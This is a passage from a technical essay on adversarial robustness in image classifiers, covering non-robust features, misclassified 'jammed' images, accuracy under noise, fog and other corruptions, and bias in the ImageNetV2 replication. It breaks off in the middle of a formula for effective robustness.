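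To test this idea, they used a low-pass filter. The Fourier transform describes any picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that repeat every few pixels. The filter deletes all waves that repeat more often than a chosen cutoff and rebuilds the picture from the rest. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a cutoff of 50 removes patterns that repeat more often than about every 4.5 pixels, and a cutoff of 30 removes those that repeat more often than about every 7.5 pixels. The result looks blurred, but a person can usually still recognise the object.

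With a filter cutoff of 30, the standard network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on images that only it had labelled correctly. With a cutoff of 50, its accuracy on the jammed images rose from 0% to 31.8%. The two changes come from different filters, but their directions fit the idea that fine detail had helped the network with the first group and misled it on the second.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether fine detail is misleading by itself. They combined the fine waves of a jammed image with the broad waves of an image that both networks had labelled correctly. If the fine detail signalled the wrong class on its own, the standard network should often give the combined image the jammed image's wrong label. It did so in only 0.17% of random pairs. When they split a jammed image and rebuilt it from its own parts, the network kept its original answer in 99.9% of cases, so the procedure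 itself does almost no damage.

They conclude that the fine detail misleads only when it lines up with the structure of its own image, which they call "spectral-spatial locking". They may be right, but the test lacks a comparison with fine detail from correctly labelled images, which might also fail to carry its label to a new picture. In that case, the 0.17% would reflect the strength of the broad waves in the receiving image and would not distinguish jammed images from others.

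Slight cropping also had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues cut 2% off the edges of every image, enlarged the rest to the original size, and sorted all the images again. Of the 2,140 jammed images, 738 left the group because the standard network was now right or the adversarially trained one was now wrong, and 873 other images entered it. Crops of 4%, 6% and 8% replaced more of the original members, but the group had about 2,270 to 2,290 images after every crop. Zhang and colleagues infer that harmful features are a lasting property of the model and its data, and that a small change only moves the harm from some images to others.

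### How many such images to expect by chance

Some non-robust features must mislead on some ordinary pictures, simply because no feature is perfect. A noisier version of the worked example shows how this happens. Suppose the shape and the faint texture each give the right answer on 84.1% of pictures, with independent noise. A classifier that adds the two together is right on 92.1%, so the texture is clearly worth using. Comparing this classifier with one that uses shape alone gives these groups:

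| Correct | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 81.5% |
| Shape and texture only | 10.7% |
| Shape alone only | 2.7% |
| Neither | 5.2% |

On 2.7% of the pictures, the texture turns a right answer into a wrong one. It is the same helpful texture as in the other pictures, but here the noise happened to push it toward the wrong class. The two groups of pictures on which the classifiers disagree look rather like the 10.0% and 4.3% that Zhang and colleagues found, although the example contains no special class of harmful features.

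Real networks also disagree for a second reason, unrelated to non-robust features. Training starts from random parameter values and shows the pictures in a random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Even rounding differences in the hardware can change the resulting network. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the same starting values and picture order. On graphics processors, the finished networks still gave different labels to 3.7% of the test pictures.

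*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared two standard ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. On 8.5% of the images, one network was right and the other was wrong. Both were about 76% accurate, so each must have been the only one right on roughly 4.2% of the images. That is almost the size of the jammed group, though neither network was adversarially trained.

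The results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues lead to a similar number. They retrained a version of ResNet-50 that labels 76% of ImageNet images correctly. A second run gave a different label to 5.9% of the images that the first run labelled correctly, or about 4.5% of all images. Because the two runs are about equally accurate, the second must also correct about as many errors as it introduces, which is about 19% of the first run's errors. The adversarially trained network of Zhang and colleagues correctly labelled 2,140 of the 11,927 images that the standard network got wrong, or 18%.

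The size of the jammed group is therefore no evidence that adversarial training protects a network from misleading features. A newly trained standard network would probably have corrected about as many errors. The comparison is inexact because the adversarially trained network is almost 6 percentage points less accurate than the standard one. A standard network with equally low accuracy might correct fewer errors, in which case adversarial training would account for part of the group.

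A less accurate model does not always correct fewer of the ResNet-50's errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also compared their ResNet-50 with VGG19, an older design with an accuracy of 74.2%. Exactly one of the two was right on 12.3% of the images, and given their accuracies, VGG19 alone was right on about 5%. This does not show that the ResNet-50 is affected by jammers that leave VGG19 unaffected.

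Zhang and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained networks, and for each one the jammed group made up between 3.1% and 5.3% of the images. They take this stability as a sign that jamming is a general phenomenon, but ordinary disagreement between networks would also look stable. For ResNet-50, the group shrinks as adversarial training gets stronger, from 4.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to 3.6% at a budget of 3. If adversarially trained networks classify these images correctly because they are free of non-robust features, one might expect the group to grow instead, although the falling accuracy of the more strongly trained networks could hide that growth.

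### Why the jammed images improve after a change

The filter and crop results do not depend on the size of the group, so they could still support the idea of jammers. But how Zhang and colleagues selected the images makes some improvement almost certain. The standard network is wrong on every jammed image by definition, so its accuracy on the group starts at 0% and no change to the images can lower it.

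Suppose that 10,000 images are so hard to classify that any slight change gives the network a new, independent 50% chance of being right. It gets about 5,000 of the original images right and 5,000 wrong. Cropping all of them slightly corrects about 2,500 of the errors and turns about 2,500 of the correct answers into errors. Accuracy rises from 0% to 50% on the images the network first got wrong and falls from 100% to 50% on those it first got right, so overall accuracy does not change. Someone who looked only at the original errors might think that the crop had removed something harmful.

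Many real images are close calls, though the results on them are not purely random. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared 13 variants of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet. All of them were right on 48.2% of the images and all were wrong on 14.3%, so the variants differed in correctness only on the remaining 37.5%. Errors are also much less stable than correct answers. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues retrained their network, the label changed on 44.8% of the images it had got wrong. A set of images that one network gets wrong and another can get right will therefore include many close calls.

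Several details in the study by Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. After the 2% crop, about a third of the jammed images left their group. The reported overlap implies that about a quarter of the images that only the standard network had classified correctly also left their group. So the turnover is not limited to images on which something supposedly misleads the network.

The standard network's confidence in its wrong answers on the jammed images was also fairly low, averaging 52%, compared with 66% on images that only it got right. The adversarially trained network averaged 46% on the jammed images, and Zhang and colleagues take the standard network's higher confidence as a sign that a strong but brittle feature dominates. However, adversarially trained networks may be less confident in general, and for the two vision transformers in the study (networks of a different design), the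 standard version was less confident than the adversarially trained one.

The jammed images also differ greatly from one network design to another. Zhang and colleagues compared the groups for pairs of designs, dividing the number of images in both groups by the number in at least one. The result was usually below 0.15. This would be expected if many of the images were close calls that one network happened to get wrong. It is harder to explain if the misleading patterns belong to the data, because Ilyas and colleagues argue that different networks learn similar non-robust features, and that this is why an attack on one network often works on another.

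None of this rules out natural jammers. The filter may well correct more errors in the jammed group than chance would, but we can't tell from the study because Zhang and colleagues never compare two standard networks. They also report no filter result for the 9,787 images that neither network got right. That result would at least show how a low-pass filter affects errors in general, though it would be a poor substitute for a second standard network because those images are harder on average.

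The missing control would be easy to run. A researcher would train a second standard ResNet-50, collect the images that it gets right and the first one gets wrong, and run the same filter and crop tests on them. To control for accuracy, the researcher could stop training the second network early, at 70.4%. If the first network's accuracy on this group also rose to about 32% after filtering, the selection of unstable errors would be enough to explain the recovery. If it rose to only 15%, say, then the errors that adversarial training avoids would depend unusually strongly on fine detail, which would support the idea of jammers.

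Even that result would not show that non-robust features cause the errors. The filter removes all detail above a certain fineness, whether or not an attacker could reverse it with a small change, and it leaves any broad but faint patterns in place. A study would also have to show that small attacks exploit the same patterns that cause the errors.

The filter results suggest that fine detail helped the standard network on far more ordinary test images than it harmed. At a cutoff of 50, the filter corrected about 680 of the 2,140 jammed images. It caused about 4,900 new errors, roughly seven times as many, among the images that both networks had labelled correctly. Some of these errors probably occurred because the network had never seen filtered pictures in training.

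## Noise, blur and other corruptions

Corruption tests don't target a classifier's weak points, so it isn't obvious why a classifier that relies on non-robust features should do worse on them. There is a good mathematical reason to expect this for random noise, but the evidence on fog suggests the opposite.

### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under attack and errors in random noise come from the same weakness. They start with a linear classifier, which picks one of two labels by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixel values. If we treat each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, a flat boundary separates the two labels. When the classifier correctly labels a picture at a straight-line distance d from this boundary, all the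 errors near that picture lie on the far side, in a region called a half-space.

Now add an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise moves the picture in every direction at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. Along any single direction, the movement is again a normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The noisy copy crosses the boundary when this number exceeds d. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is therefore

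p = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

Suppose that σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. A normal random number falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, so the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise consists of n random numbers whose squares average σ², so its typical length is σ√n. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the typical length is 38.8. The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy.

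The gap comes from the number of pixels. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 pixel values, the same noise has a length of 5.54, while the nearest error is still only 0.23 away. Almost all of the random noise runs parallel to the decision boundary, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into moving toward it.

The formula also indicates how hard it is to resist attacks. For its nearest error to be 0.5 away, an ordinary ℓ2 budget, a linear classifier can misclassify only about one in 3.5 million noisy copies at σ = 0.1.

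Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most pictures were close to the line the formula predicts. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Adversarial training and training on noisy pictures each increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate.

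### Where the linear assumption breaks down

A real network's boundary can bend, and a picture can have several wrong classes around it. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, which is reasonably close, but an attack aimed at any wrong class found a picture labelled "indri" at only 0.024.

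A region of errors can also be so thin that random noise rarely lands in it, even if the region comes very close to the picture. A low error rate in noise therefore does not prove that a classifier resists attack. A high error rate is better evidence that the classifier is vulnerable. If a fraction p of the noisy copies are misclassified, and p is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This guarantee applies to the noisy copies, not to the original picture.

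Ford and colleagues found one clear exception to the link, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. This network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones. With noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for a standard network.

The relation also holds only for the ℓ2 norm. Accuracy in noise can't show how much even a linear classifier relies on features that are non-robust under the ℓ∞ norm, such as the faint texture in the earlier worked example.

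### Adding one frequency at a time

Ford and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, which includes corruptions other than random noise. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, and accuracy on shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) from 59.3% to 82.8%. But it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 77.0% on pictures with reduced contrast and from 90.4% to 72.7% on pictures with fog.

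Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for the reason in the wave patterns that make up a picture. They took one wave at a time, scaled it to an ℓ2 norm of 4, added it to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and recorded how often a network was wrong. They did this for every wave and plotted the error rates on a square map, with the broadest waves at the centre and the finest at the edges.

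On this map, the standard network made many errors for all but the broadest waves. An adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at middle and high frequencies but somewhat more at the very lowest, and a network trained on noisy pictures showed nearly the same pattern. The difference at the lowest frequencies was clearer when Yin and colleagues added random noise that contained only the broadest waves. The standard network then made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

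Corruptions differ in whether they mostly affect an image's low frequencies, which carry broad patterns, or its high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but most of a natural image's strength is at low frequencies, so noise mainly obscures fine detail. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues measured how much of each corruption was at high frequencies and found that adversarial training tended to help more when that share was larger.

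They conclude that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns. More recently, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes the same shift as typical of adversarial training, and *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks exploit middle and high frequencies in standard networks but low and middle frequencies in adversarially trained ones.

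Non-robust features include broad patterns as well as fine detail, though. On Yin and colleagues' map, the standard network was sensitive to waves of nearly every frequency, so an attacker limited to fairly broad waves would still find errors. This is why blurring or compressing a picture is a poor defence.

### Fog, and a failed attempt to fix it

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C pictures at each of five fog levels. The first three rows are from Ford and colleagues, and the last two are from Yin and colleagues, who trained their own standard network.

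| Training | 1 (lightest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (heaviest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 86.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 44.2% |
| Random noise | 91.5% | 86.1% | 77.9% | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Standard (second network) | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Noise with the spectrum of fog | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

In light fog, the adversarially trained network is about 8 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, which is no more than its deficit on ordinary pictures. In the heaviest fog it is 32 points behind, so its lower accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot fully explain the gap. The gap is almost as large under the strongest reduction in contrast, where the standard network is 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

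Yin and colleagues tested whether training the network on noise made of broad waves would make it less sensitive to them and more accurate in fog. They used "fog noise", which has the same average strength as the fog corruption at every frequency. The trained network became less sensitive to broad waves on their map, but its accuracy fell at every level of fog, from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest.

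Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because natural pictures have most of their content in the broad waves, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much accuracy, but it cannot ignore the broad waves in the same way. The fog noise is also a rather poor imitation of fog. It matches the strength of each wave but not the alignment of the waves, which is what makes fog look like fog. Either way, the frequency of a corruption is not enough to predict what training will help against it.

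Training on a more varied set of pictures worked better. AutoAugment trains a network on a mixture of image transformations, which its designers chose for good accuracy on ordinary pictures. Yin and colleagues removed the transformations that change brightness and contrast to make the test fair. The network still averaged 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 81.0% after adversarial training, and it was more accurate than the standard network on foggy pictures (94.6% against 90.0%). It did worse than the standard network only on pixelated pictures.

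### Medical images

Mouton and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly in April 2026. They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT scans of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each task, they trained three networks of the same design.

The first network trained on the original pictures and could use all features. To get a second that uses only non-robust features, the researchers repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, with random target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They trained the third adversarially with the same budget. They then tested all three on the ordinary test set and on MedMNIST-C, a corrupted version with noise, blur, compression, contrast changes and other alterations. The scores are balanced accuracies, which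 count each class equally however many pictures it has.

| Task | Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | All features | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | All features | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

On the corrupted scans in OctMNIST, which has four classes, the standard network did little better than random guessing. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on clean scans but raised it by 33 on corrupted ones. The adversarially trained networks did best on corrupted images in four of the five tasks.

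The networks that had learned only non-robust features scored well above chance on clean images (59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%). On corrupted images, most fell nearly to chance, as we would expect if corruptions destroy non-robust features.

PneumoniaMNIST is the exception, because the adversarially trained network was not the best on corrupted X-rays. The network with only non-robust features scored 81.62% on clean X-rays and also did well on corrupted ones, but its accuracy under attack was practically zero. Some features in chest X-rays seem to stay usable under ordinary noise and blur even though a tiny chosen change can reverse them, so non-robust features do not have to be fragile in general.

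Mouton and colleagues list several limits to their study. They tested only artificial corruptions, not images from an independent source. They did not train any network on the corruptions, though doing so might have narrowed the gap. All their networks were convolutional and used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They also report averages over all corruptions, so we can't tell whether reduced contrast hurt the adversarially trained networks here, as it did on CIFAR-10.

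### Dropped features or altered training pictures?

Adversarial training discourages non-robust features, but it also shows the network altered pictures. Seeing altered pictures might help with corruptions even if the network kept using non-robust features. The study of medical images cannot distinguish these two explanations because it did not include a network trained on pictures with random changes of the same size.

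Training on random noise does about as well on average as adversarial training. Ford and colleagues report 81.2% on CIFAR-10-C after training on noise and 80.9% after adversarial training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that the result depends on how many training pictures have noise added. When they added noise to every picture, the network became tuned to that one noise level, did worse with less noise, and scored 80.5%. Adding noise to only half of the pictures fixed this and raised the score to 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for their best adversarially trained network. This comparison somewhat favours training on noise, since CIFAR-10-C contains several types of noise.

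The comparison also doesn't fully separate the explanations, because training on noise probably discourages some non-robust features too. The half-space relation implies that a network that is right more often in noise tends to have its nearest errors farther away. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise improved resistance to attack, though less than adversarial training did.

A cleaner test would be a network that becomes more accurate on corrupted pictures while staying vulnerable to attack. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks that come close to this. One learned from unaltered pictures, with an extra loss term that rewarded it for being more sensitive to broad waves than to fine ones. Its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.3% in Gaussian noise and from 50.2% to 55.1% on pictures blurred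 as if seen through rippled glass. It still misclassified every picture under a strong attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The other network trained on single-step attacks, made with the quick method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It learned to resist those attacks, but its accuracy was only 0.01% under a stronger attack with many small steps, so it must still have relied on features that an attacker can reverse within the budget. Yet its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 69.4%, more than 20 percentage points above the standard network's. This doesn't rule out a link between the gain and non-robust features, because the network may have resisted smaller attacks better than the standard network did.

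Further evidence comes from Kireev and colleagues, who adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different ℓ∞ budgets. On corrupted pictures, a standard network scored 74.5%, a network trained with a budget of 1/255 scored 82.7%, and one trained with the usual 8/255 scored 73.8%. If corruption accuracy depended only on how few non-robust features a network uses, the largest budget should have been best. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with stronger training. This seems right, and it means that a little adversarial training can bring most of the benefit.

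Altered training pictures are not enough by themselves, either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports on networks that researchers trained further on blurred or noisy ImageNet pictures. The networks that trained on blur got better at blur and gained almost nothing on noise, and those that trained on noise gained almost nothing on blur. (The title calls this training "adversarial", although nobody chose the blur or noise to fool a particular model.)

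A result from Yin and colleagues suggests that the successful methods all make a network rely less on fine detail. They put a low-pass filter in front of a network to remove fine detail from its images in both training and testing. Without any noise or adversarial attacks in training, this network averaged 83.0% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly more than their networks trained adversarially or on noise. Like those networks, it did worse than the standard network in fog, scoring 81.9% against 90.0%.

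Lower sensitivity to fine detail seems to help against noise and blur. Adversarial training can reduce that sensitivity, because many non-robust features consist of fine detail, but a filter or a suitable loss can too. I would therefore be reading "dropping features" narrowly if I took it to mean dropping only the features an attacker can reverse.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of adversarial training often report corruption scores, but few break them down by type. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares many versions of adversarial training at the highest severity. With a ResNet-18, the basic method scored 75.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 41.4% on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes. The paper's own method trains separate copies of a network on ordinary pictures, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks, and regularly averages the copies' parameters. It scored 77.8% and 49.1%. The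 paper gives no score for a standard network, so readers can compare the versions with each other but can't tell whether adversarial training helps.

They do allow a comparison between networks that resist attack about equally well. On CIFAR-100, a method called MSD and a two-copy version of the paper's own method were right on 23.6% and 24.0% of pictures under strong ℓ∞ attacks, and on 34.4% and 34.2% under ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-100-C, they scored 23.0% and 48.5%. The MSD scores look odd, though, and may come from a faulty run. On a related CIFAR-10 test, MSD scored 48.0% with one network and 85.8% with a larger one, and no other method had such a jump. If the CIFAR-100-C scores are right, resistance to attack is a very poor guide to accuracy on corrupted pictures.

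*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) covered a broader sample, using a public collection of networks that different teams had trained to resist attack. Networks with higher accuracy under attack also tended to do better on CIFAR-10-C, and those trained against ℓ2 attacks often scored much higher on it than a standard network. The more resistant networks were often more accurate on ordinary images too, which could account for part of the correlation.

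*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares, by corruption type, adversarial training with a training schedule that imitates how a child's visual sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop. Adversarial training did better on JPEG compression, but the schedule did as well or better on most other corruptions. Most of the schedule's benefit came from the part that imitates contrast sensitivity.

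Adversarial training has helped much less on larger pictures than on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes and chose the best budget for each norm. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 47.5% to only 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and 48.4% with ℓ2 training.

Corruptions are still a problem for models trained on far more data. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives ImageNet-C scores for CLIP, a model that learned from captioned web images without adversarial training. CLIP correctly classified 13% to 14% of pictures with the three types of noise, 37.0% with fog and 55.0% with changed brightness. That order fits the frequency account. However, CLIP scored only 17.6% with changed contrast, which is a low-frequency corruption but hurt it almost as much as noise did.

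Comparing ImageNet-C scores across studies also takes some care, because the public files are JPEGs. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy images against the strongest Gaussian noise. It was right 57% of the time when they added the noise themselves but only 10% of the time on the public files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

### Which corruptions the hypothesis predicts

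Chan and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model which relies less on non-robust features does better on corrupted pictures. They used 19 types of corruption to compare a standard network with one trained against strong ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. The table lists some of these corruptions, from those that mostly change broad waves to those that mostly change fine ones. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost compared with clean pictures.

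| CIFAR-10 pictures | Standard | Adversarially trained | Standard: points lost | Adversarially trained: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.1% | 79.3% | – | – |
| Fog | 86.2% | 56.4% | 7 | 23 |
| Contrast | 75.1% | 41.2% | 18 | 38 |
| Brightness | 91.6% | 76.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Snow | 79.5% | 73.7% | 14 | 6 |
| Zoom blur | 76.4% | 74.8% | 17 | 5 |
| Pixelation | 72.9% | 77.5% | 20 | 2 |
| Gaussian blur | 73.4% | 73.7% | 20 | 6 |
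| Glass blur | 50.2% | 73.3% | 43 | 6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.8% | 77.6% | 15 | 2 |
| Shot noise | 59.6% | 76.2% | 33 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 75.2% | 44 | 4 |

How well the hypothesis does depends on the measure. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on only seven of the 19 types: the four kinds of noise, glass blur, pixelation and, narrowly, Gaussian blur. It lost fewer points of accuracy on 16 types, all except fog, contrast and brightness. But counting lost points favors a less accurate network, because corruption can't lower its accuracy on the hard pictures it already gets wrong. A fair count of the types that support the hypothesis is probably between seven and 16.

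The milder training of Kireev and colleagues is a useful comparison here because it lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points. Their network trained against small ℓ2 attacks beat the standard one in each of the four groups of corruption on CIFAR-10-C (noise, blur, weather and digital), though it still did worse on fog and contrast. So the hypothesis holds up well for noise, pixelation and the kinds of blur that damage fine detail most. The results for snow and JPEG compression are less certain because they depend on how much the training lowers ordinary accuracy. The prediction is wrong for fog and contrast, at least on CIFAR-10, and no choice of attack budget seems to change that.

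These results come from artificially altered pictures, and Taori and colleagues found that gains on such pictures do not necessarily carry over to newly collected photographs.

Fog can also expose a shortcut. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies tasks where the class should depend on texture, which is fairly fine detail. Networks trained on these tasks relied heavily on broad waves instead, so blur did little harm but fog did a lot. Removing the broad waves from the pictures raised accuracy in fog by up to 40% but made the networks more vulnerable to blur. An attacker limited to changes of a few brightness steps could probably do little to such broad patterns, so a network can depend on them, fail in fog, and still have few non-robust features.

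## Newly collected test sets and other natural variation

Newly collected test sets contain ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects, taken by other people and not degraded by noise or fog. If non-robust features tend to be specific to one dataset, a model that relies on them should do worse on these photographs. Researchers have studied this most closely with ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set.

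### Building ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues gathered candidate photographs from Flickr for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Online workers then saw grids of 48 pictures with a definition of the class, and ticked the pictures that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who ticked it. A clear picture of a goldfish might score 100%, and an orange blur in a pond might score much less.

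The grids also contained pictures from the original test set, so the researchers could estimate how selection frequencies were spread within each original class. They drew ten new pictures per class to match that spread. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new ones did too. They then checked the 10,000 pictures by hand and removed wrong labels.

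Most models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the new pictures. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the ranking hardly changed. The models in first and fourth place moved to third and first, while ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet 64th. A simple formula describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

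For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the original pictures, the formula gives 66.7%. The network actually scored 67.0%.

Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, because the random error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. The results also count against overfitting to the test set, which was a concern because researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same pictures. Overfitting should have made the newest models gain less on the new pictures than on the old ones, but each extra point on the old test set went with 1.11 points on the new one.

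Recht and colleagues also show how a harder test set could produce such a regular pattern. In their model, each picture has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

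If σ is 1 on both test sets and the new pictures are harder by 0.5 on average, a classifier with 82.9% accuracy on the old set drops to 72.5%, and one with 56.5% drops to 42.5%. Both predicted accuracies are close to the real ones, although the model contains no information about which features a classifier uses.

### Why the new pictures were harder

The researchers drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. One contained only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and the other contained the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class. The original test pictures had an average selection frequency of 71%.

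| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequencies of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most frequently selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but average accuracy varies by about 14 points between them. Models did worse on the matched set than on the original, which was puzzling because the matched set had a slightly higher selection frequency and should have been no harder.

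Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the discrepancy to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is. They compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips 10,000 fair coins ten times each, about ten will land heads every time. Those ten would be matched with coins that always land heads, although further flips would show the difference.

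Many of the Flickr candidates were unclear pictures, so a candidate with a high score had often received it by chance, because of which workers happened to judge it. An original test picture with the same score was more likely to be clear, because it had already passed ImageNet's own selection. Engstrom and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of the process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the selection frequencies of the original test set, and the rest has those of the unfiltered candidates. The number of workers per picture is n, and α and β describe the spread of frequencies among the candidates. With α = β = 2, 29% of the new set would resemble unfiltered candidates if ten workers judged each picture, and 9% would if 40 did.

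They then had 40 workers judge each picture. The original test pictures now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was less clear. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the researchers admitted only workers with a good record. They also repeated the original matching with five workers per picture instead of ten. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the frequencies was the cause.

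To estimate the drop without this bias, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new pictures so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original set. Using the 40-worker frequencies directly reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. A statistical model that allows for the remaining noise in those frequencies gave 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5. The slope of the line also fell, from 1.13 in their own fit to 1.01. After the correction, there is no clear sign that better models lose less, which weakens the argument against overfitting.

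The remaining 3.6 points may include more bias of the same kind. For example, some workers tick pictures more readily than others, and the statistical model doesn't account for this. The rest could come from overfitting or from a real difference between the two collections.

### What a drop caused by non-robust features would look like

Suppose a faint pattern was correlated with the label in the original ImageNet but not in the new photographs. A standard network would lose whatever accuracy it had gained from the pattern, while an adversarially trained network would lose little because it would barely have used the pattern.

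Two ResNet-50 networks from Zhang and colleagues give a rough size for this effect. The standard one has 76.1% ordinary accuracy, and the one trained against the largest attacks has 62.8%. For networks with these accuracies, the ImageNetV2 formula predicts 64.3% and 49.5% on the new pictures. If non-robust features caused the whole drop, and the second network used none of them, its accuracy would stay near 62.8%, about 13 points above the formula's prediction. After the correction for bias, only 3.6 points of the average drop need another explanation, so the second network's advantage would be closer to 4 points.

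Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network in this way, on their reproduced version of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was almost exactly on the trend for the other models. Results on the most frequently selected pictures also count against the idea. Those pictures came from the same candidates, so they should lack the trace as well. Models still did better on them than on the original test set, although very easy pictures could hide a small loss.

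### Effective and relative robustness

A single network proves little, and raw accuracies are hard to compare because adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy as well. Taori and colleagues therefore use two measures. They fit a curve β to 78 standard models, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x. (They fit a straight line after converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.) The effective robustness of a model f is

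ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

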